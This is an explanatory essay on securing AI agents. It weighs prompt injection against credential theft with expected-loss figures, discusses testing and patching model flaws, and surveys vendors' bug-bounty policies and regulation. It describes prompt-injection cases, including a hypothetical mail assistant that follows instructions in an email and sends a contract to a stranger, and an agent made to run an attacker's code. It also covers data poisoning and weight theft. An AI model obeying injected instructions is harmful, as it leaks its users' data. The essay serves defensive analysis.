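An invented example shows how greater damage affects the rest of the dispute. A company expects a 1% chance each year that someone will steal the credentials for one of its systems, which would cost it £100,000, so its expected loss is £1,000 a year. It then replaces the system with an AI agent that can reach far more of its data. The same theft would now cost £2 million, which raises the expected loss to £20,000 a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year that a prompt injection will succeed against the agent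 and do the same damage, the expected loss rises to £120,000. The company then cuts the agent's privileges so that neither attack could cost more than £200,000.

| System | Chance of credential theft | Chance of prompt injection | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional system | 1% | 0% | £100,000 | £1,000 |
| Agent with wide access | 1% | 0% | £2 million | £20,000 |
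| The same agent, open to prompt injection | 1% | 5% | £2 million | £120,000 |
| The agent with less privilege | 1% | 5% | £200,000 | £12,000 |

As with the mail service, the higher chance and the higher damage multiply, so prompt injection adds £100,000 here instead of £5,000. Old entry points also matter more. Better login controls that halved the chance of credential theft would save £500 a year on the conventional system and £10,000 on the agent with wide access. Someone who believes AI changes only the impact of a breach therefore has good reason to care about entry points, including any that AI adds.

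Cutting the agent's privileges reduces the expected loss by 90% whichever view is right. The loss falls from £20,000 to £2,000 if prompt injection isn't a threat, and from £120,000 to £12,000 if it is. In this example, the cut reduces the loss more than a perfect defence against prompt injection, which would leave a loss of £20,000. The company can therefore remove permissions the agent doesn't need without first settling the argument about attack surfaces.

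An organisation may have to settle the dispute before taking away permissions the agent needs. Suppose the cut makes employees do some of the agent's work themselves, at a cost of £30,000 a year. That is worth paying if the cut saves £108,000, but not if it saves £18,000. The dispute therefore matters less for whether to limit permissions than for how much inconvenience to accept.

The example also assumes that both attacks go through the agent's account. If the thief steals an administrator's password instead, reducing the agent's privilege doesn't reduce the damage the thief can do. Credential theft would still contribute £20,000 and prompt injection £10,000, for a total of £30,000. The company would also have to reduce the administrator's privilege, which has nothing to do with AI.

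### What is left without the access

If a company took away all of an AI system's credentials and tools and left it able only to answer questions, any damage a breach could still do would come from the AI itself, not from the access people had given it.

An attacker who breaches an AI system can reach other data and tools through it only if the system has access to them. The extra damage from this reach therefore comes almost entirely from the system's access, although an agent may also save the attacker some effort by doing the searching.

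Silent corruption does less damage when the poisoned model can't approve a loan itself, but the model can still recommend one to an employee who trusts it. AI gives the attacker somewhere to hide the corruption, and the potential damage depends on which decisions people let the model's answers determine.

Limiting what a company's own agent may do doesn't make the theft of the model's weights any less serious, because the file's value and the danger to outsiders both come from what the model learned in training. The thief doesn't need the permissions the company gave its agent, since the file will run on other computers with whatever tools the thief connects to it. If the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, it can then do so for the thief.

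For most companies, which rent a model and connect it to their own data, the extra damage therefore comes largely from their own decisions about access, and they can prevent much of it by changing those decisions. The few companies that hold the weights of the most capable models can't do the same, because the model itself is what they most need to protect.

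## Whether ordinary security practice is enough

When somebody reports a flaw in a software company's product, engineers reproduce it and find the cause, and the company issues a patch and checks that it works. A company that runs AI systems has to know how much of this routine it can keep, whether it thinks AI changes the attack surface or only the impact of a breach.

### CISA's case for ordinary testing

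CISA thinks the company can keep most of its ordinary security practice. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa argue that AI should be tested within the established process for testing software. (Spring also co-wrote CISA's earlier article, with Lai.) They accept that testers will need some different tools but see no reason for a separate process. People who want one say that AI can endanger lives, has to cope with unfamiliar situations and behaves unpredictably. Spring and Bawa reply that all of this was true of software long before AI.

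Spring and Bawa's example of danger to life is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Spring and Bawa blame a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program happen to run in a certain order.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. One part of the program set up the beam from the first entry, while another part positioned the equipment for the second. The software apparently had no check that the two matched. The patient received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180, and died five months later.

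The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the error. Three weeks later, a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the error occurred only when somebody edited the entry fast enough.

The Therac-25 accidents are good evidence that faults can be deadly and hard to reproduce without any AI. They don't support relying on ordinary testing, which missed the fault. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug, but its protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs is not the way to make a system safe. According to The Coder Cafe (2025), a later fatal overdose came from a different defect, a counter that ran past its maximum and let the machine skip a safety check. The lesson about protective circuits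 applies quite well to AI, since limits on an agent's permissions also limit the harm a fault can cause.

Spring and Bawa cite automatic brakes as an example of a system that must handle unfamiliar situations, such as slick roads and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly. Engineers know how to test for these, and some of their methods should work for AI. But an attacker, unlike a pedestrian, can study the system and keep changing the input until it fails.

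They cite Rice's theorem to show that software is unpredictable. Roughly, the theorem is that no general method can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never revealing a password. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that ignores its input and only prints "hello" won't reveal a password.

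The theorem isn't the main obstacle with a language model either. A model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all, but in practice there are far too many. Musser and colleagues list the difficulty of testing the full range of inputs among the ways AI differs from traditional software.

Spring and Bawa's last example is a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server. They say that changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine. Dounin (2021) is more cautious in *nginx security advisory (CVE-2021-23017)*. A crafted reply from a name server, which translates website names into network addresses, could overwrite one byte of memory. That could crash a process or "potentially" let the attacker run code. The attack also required a certain setting, and the attacker had to be able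 to forge the name server's replies.

The NGINX flaw shows that a tiny fault in ordinary software can have a disproportionate effect. However, Rapid7's *Red Hat* (2021), an entry in a vulnerability database, traces it to an off-by-one error in a single function. Dounin's announcement lists the affected versions and links to a patch, so an administrator could install version 1.20.1 and do nothing more about the flaw. No such one-time fix is available for a model that follows instructions in strangers' emails.

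Spring and Bawa therefore make a good case for having the same organisation test AI and other software, with the same planning and standards, though they concede that AI requires "some adaptation". Their examples give much less support to the idea that a company can use its usual process to handle what the tests find.

### Four differences, and how they have aged

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what happens after someone finds a flaw in a machine-learning system. Lohn and Hoffman expected four differences from ordinary software. Some of these have held up better than others since language-model assistants became common.

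They expected patches to be partial and costly. In one competition to protect image classifiers from deceptive inputs, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. OpenAI once left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

In 2026, patches to models are still only partial fixes. In the tests of Qwen3-4B, a copy retrained on thousands of successful injections remained vulnerable to new ones. The cost of patching is probably less of an obstacle than it used to be for developers that release new models every few months, because they can include an improvement in the next one. In Anthropic's own comparison, injections succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. But a customer who needs a fix this week can't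 wait for the next model, which may reduce successful injections without eliminating them.

Lohn and Hoffman also expected many systems to stay vulnerable because their makers couldn't or wouldn't fix them. They compared such systems to Windows XP, which left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because no patch was available for a known flaw. A defence can create a new problem too. For example, training a model to find hidden tanks may make it easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there.

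This expectation has held up best, at least for general agents. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, yet companies still sell and use agents. In one way this is worse than the situation with Windows XP, because a hospital could plan to move to a newer version of Windows, while no supplier offers a general-purpose language model without this weakness.

Another expected difference was that a flaw might affect only one user. For example, a phone that adapts to its owner's face could have a blind spot that no other phone shares. Musser and colleagues add that a flaw may be short-lived if the developer keeps retraining the model on new data. This difference matters less for today's assistants, because thousands of companies rent the same few models, and injections that work on one model often work on others. The damage varies more, since each company connects its assistant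 to different documents and tools.

The expectation that demonstrated attacks would have little practical use has proved the least accurate. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system. The pattern fails if the system recognises the launcher in a single frame taken from a bad angle. This criticism was fair for much research on evasion, and still is for research on evading network detectors. It doesn't apply to EchoLeak, which used one email to get through the defences of a product in commercial use.

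Lohn and Hoffman concluded that responsibility would shift from vendors to users, who would have to decide how much risk to accept. They worried that existing rules could keep users from learning about weaknesses they could have worked around. The British government, for instance, had a policy of not disclosing flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software, on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such software brings no benefit, and officials might apply the same reasoning to AI.

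### One flaw of each kind

Suppose a company's model server answers anyone who can reach it because nobody turned on the login, and its mail assistant sent a contract to a stranger because it followed instructions in an email. The company tries to deal with both problems in the usual four steps.

#### Reproducing the flaw

If a server answers a tester's request without a password, it will answer the same way tomorrow. But a malicious email that worked on an AI assistant once may do nothing when the tester sends it again.

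*Securing the AI Agent*, by Tencent's Zhuque Lab, explains why the two tests differ. It divides the evidence for a flaw into four classes. Signature evidence is a pattern anyone can observe from outside, such as an exposed configuration file. Semantic evidence, such as a hidden instruction in a tool's description, requires understanding code or text. Behavioural evidence appears only when someone interacts with the running system, and statistical evidence requires many trials. The lab argues that a test is valid only if it can produce the class of evidence needed to show the flaw.

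The open server belongs to the first class, though a scanner's report about it may be wrong. Of the 1,443 vulnerability rules in the lab's own scanner, 87 raise an alert just because a certain product is present. The lab calls a finding "verified" only when the scanner has tried the exposure and received sensitive content back, and the request without a password meets that standard.

One successful email is behavioural evidence that the assistant can be fooled, but the company needs statistical evidence to know how often. If the email works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The Therac-25 engineers also failed to reproduce the error at first, but once the physicist knew that fast typing triggered it, he could practise until he produced it at will. An engineer who controls the model can also make a test repeatable by fixing the random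 choices in its output, but a slightly different email may still give a different result.

#### Locating the cause

The server's administrator can find the setting that turned the login off, or the line of code that should have checked for a password. A good log will show which email the assistant had read before it sent the contract, but not why the model followed the email's instructions. Musser and colleagues say that AI vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so there is usually no faulty line of code to find.

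A second cause is that somebody had allowed the assistant to send files to any address without asking. The company can find that permission more easily than the first cause, and as easily as the missing login.

#### Repairing it

The administrator turns on the login. Some programs that relied on the open server may stop working until their owners give them a password, but this disruption is small and predictable.

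If the company rents the assistant's model, it can't repair the model. It can report the email to the developer, who may use it in training, and it can add a filter, but neither will make the model reliably ignore instructions in emails. The company can also restrict the assistant to sending files to approved addresses. This closes the route the attacker used, but the model is still as likely to follow instructions in emails, so the next attack might cause the assistant to delete something instead.

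#### Confirming the repair

The tester repeats the request without a password, and the server refuses it. The tester should also try the server's other interfaces, but one refusal shows that this check now works. An automatic test can repeat the request after every update.

If the malicious email now fails, that shows very little, because the attacker can reword it. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that attacks of a given kind succeed less than 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts with no successes, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The result covers only the kinds of attack tested, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

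The new restriction is much easier to confirm. The tester asks the mail tool to send a file to an address that isn't on the list, and the tool rejects the request regardless of the model's output. For the prompt injection, therefore, the ordinary routine works for the permissions but not for the model.

### What vendors accept as a flaw

Vendors have to decide whether to pay people who report such problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the Edinburgh study of AI vendors' policies, shows that they have decided differently. The researchers took 264 companies from product lists by the market analyst Gartner and searched their websites, bug-bounty platforms and search engines for instructions on reporting flaws. They found 168 documents and hand-coded those that mentioned AI. They also traced changes in these vendors' policies up to August 2025.

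The researchers found no way to report a flaw of any kind at 36% of the vendors. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and a few of those did so to exclude them. The travel site Tripadvisor was the first to mention them, in 2018, when it declared attacks on its AI ineligible.

The researchers counted how many policies accept or exclude each type of report. In the table below, jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, and a hallucination is a falsehood the model made up.

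| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept reports of familiar kinds of harm, such as one customer reading another's data, whatever the attack technique. They are much less willing to accept reports about a model's output. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

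Some of the reasons for exclusion match the steps where the mail assistant caused trouble. Five vendors cited a lack of reproducibility, including Meta, which excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Two said they couldn't patch the problem. OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and directed people to a separate channel that pays no reward. These companies were saying that a bug bounty, which assumes a discrete bug and a discrete fix, is the wrong way to deal with these flaws, without denying that the flaws exist.

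The Edinburgh researchers describe a dispute over whether AI flaws are special. One side argues that a vendor that promises to keep user data private should pay for a leak whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt. The researchers think most vendors take this view, because 82% have no policy specific to AI. That figure overstates the support because it includes the 96 vendors with no reporting channel, whose silence isn't specific to AI. Among the 168 vendors with a policy or contact, about 71% don't mention AI.

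A company may fix AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, had no mention of them in its policy but patched a flaw that could let a prompt injection make the agent run an attacker's code. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

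On the other side, AI flaws seem to need different people to handle them, since they have separate reporting channels. In a deliberately provocative simplification, the researchers say that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports while data scientists receive reports about AI. Reports can also go to the wrong company, because the maker of an application often doesn't control the model inside it and may not disclose whose model it is.

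Both sides can be right about different parts of the process. The harm a flaw could cause is a good test, for both SQL and prompts, of whether a vendor should accept a report, but it doesn't help the vendor decide who should fix the flaw or when to call it fixed. Recording flaws is also difficult. In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) want a separate database because they think the standard catalogues can't describe flaws that come from data.

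A more sweeping position is that AI needs its own security disciplines. An article in SC Media claims that existing tools can record what an assistant did but not whether an attacker had manipulated it. The mail assistant's log shows that this gap is real. But the article goes too far in claiming that traditional application security doesn't directly address any of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language models. Supply-chain flaws are on that list, and ordinary tools already scan software for vulnerable components.

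### How rule-makers have answered

Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly added requirements for AI to existing security rules. For high-risk AI systems, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lists attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, so a provider would need to show more than that its servers are patched. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life, which SC Media interprets as recognition that an AI system's behaviour can change after a one-off assessment. ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets separate baseline security requirements for AI.

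In the United States, NIST is adapting controls that it already has. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists security measures such as access restrictions and record-keeping. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to write "overlays", which are selections from the catalogue with extra guidance for a particular use. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026. A presidential order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies.)

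NIST plans overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The overlays will also draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This approach is close to what Spring and Bawa recommend, since an organisation keeps its existing process and adapts the details. It also partly addresses the critics' concerns, because it includes controls written specifically for training data and model weights.

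The work has gone slowly. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers the general method and predictive models. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still listed only that outline and the original concept paper. It had no draft for assistants or agents, the systems most exposed to prompt injection.
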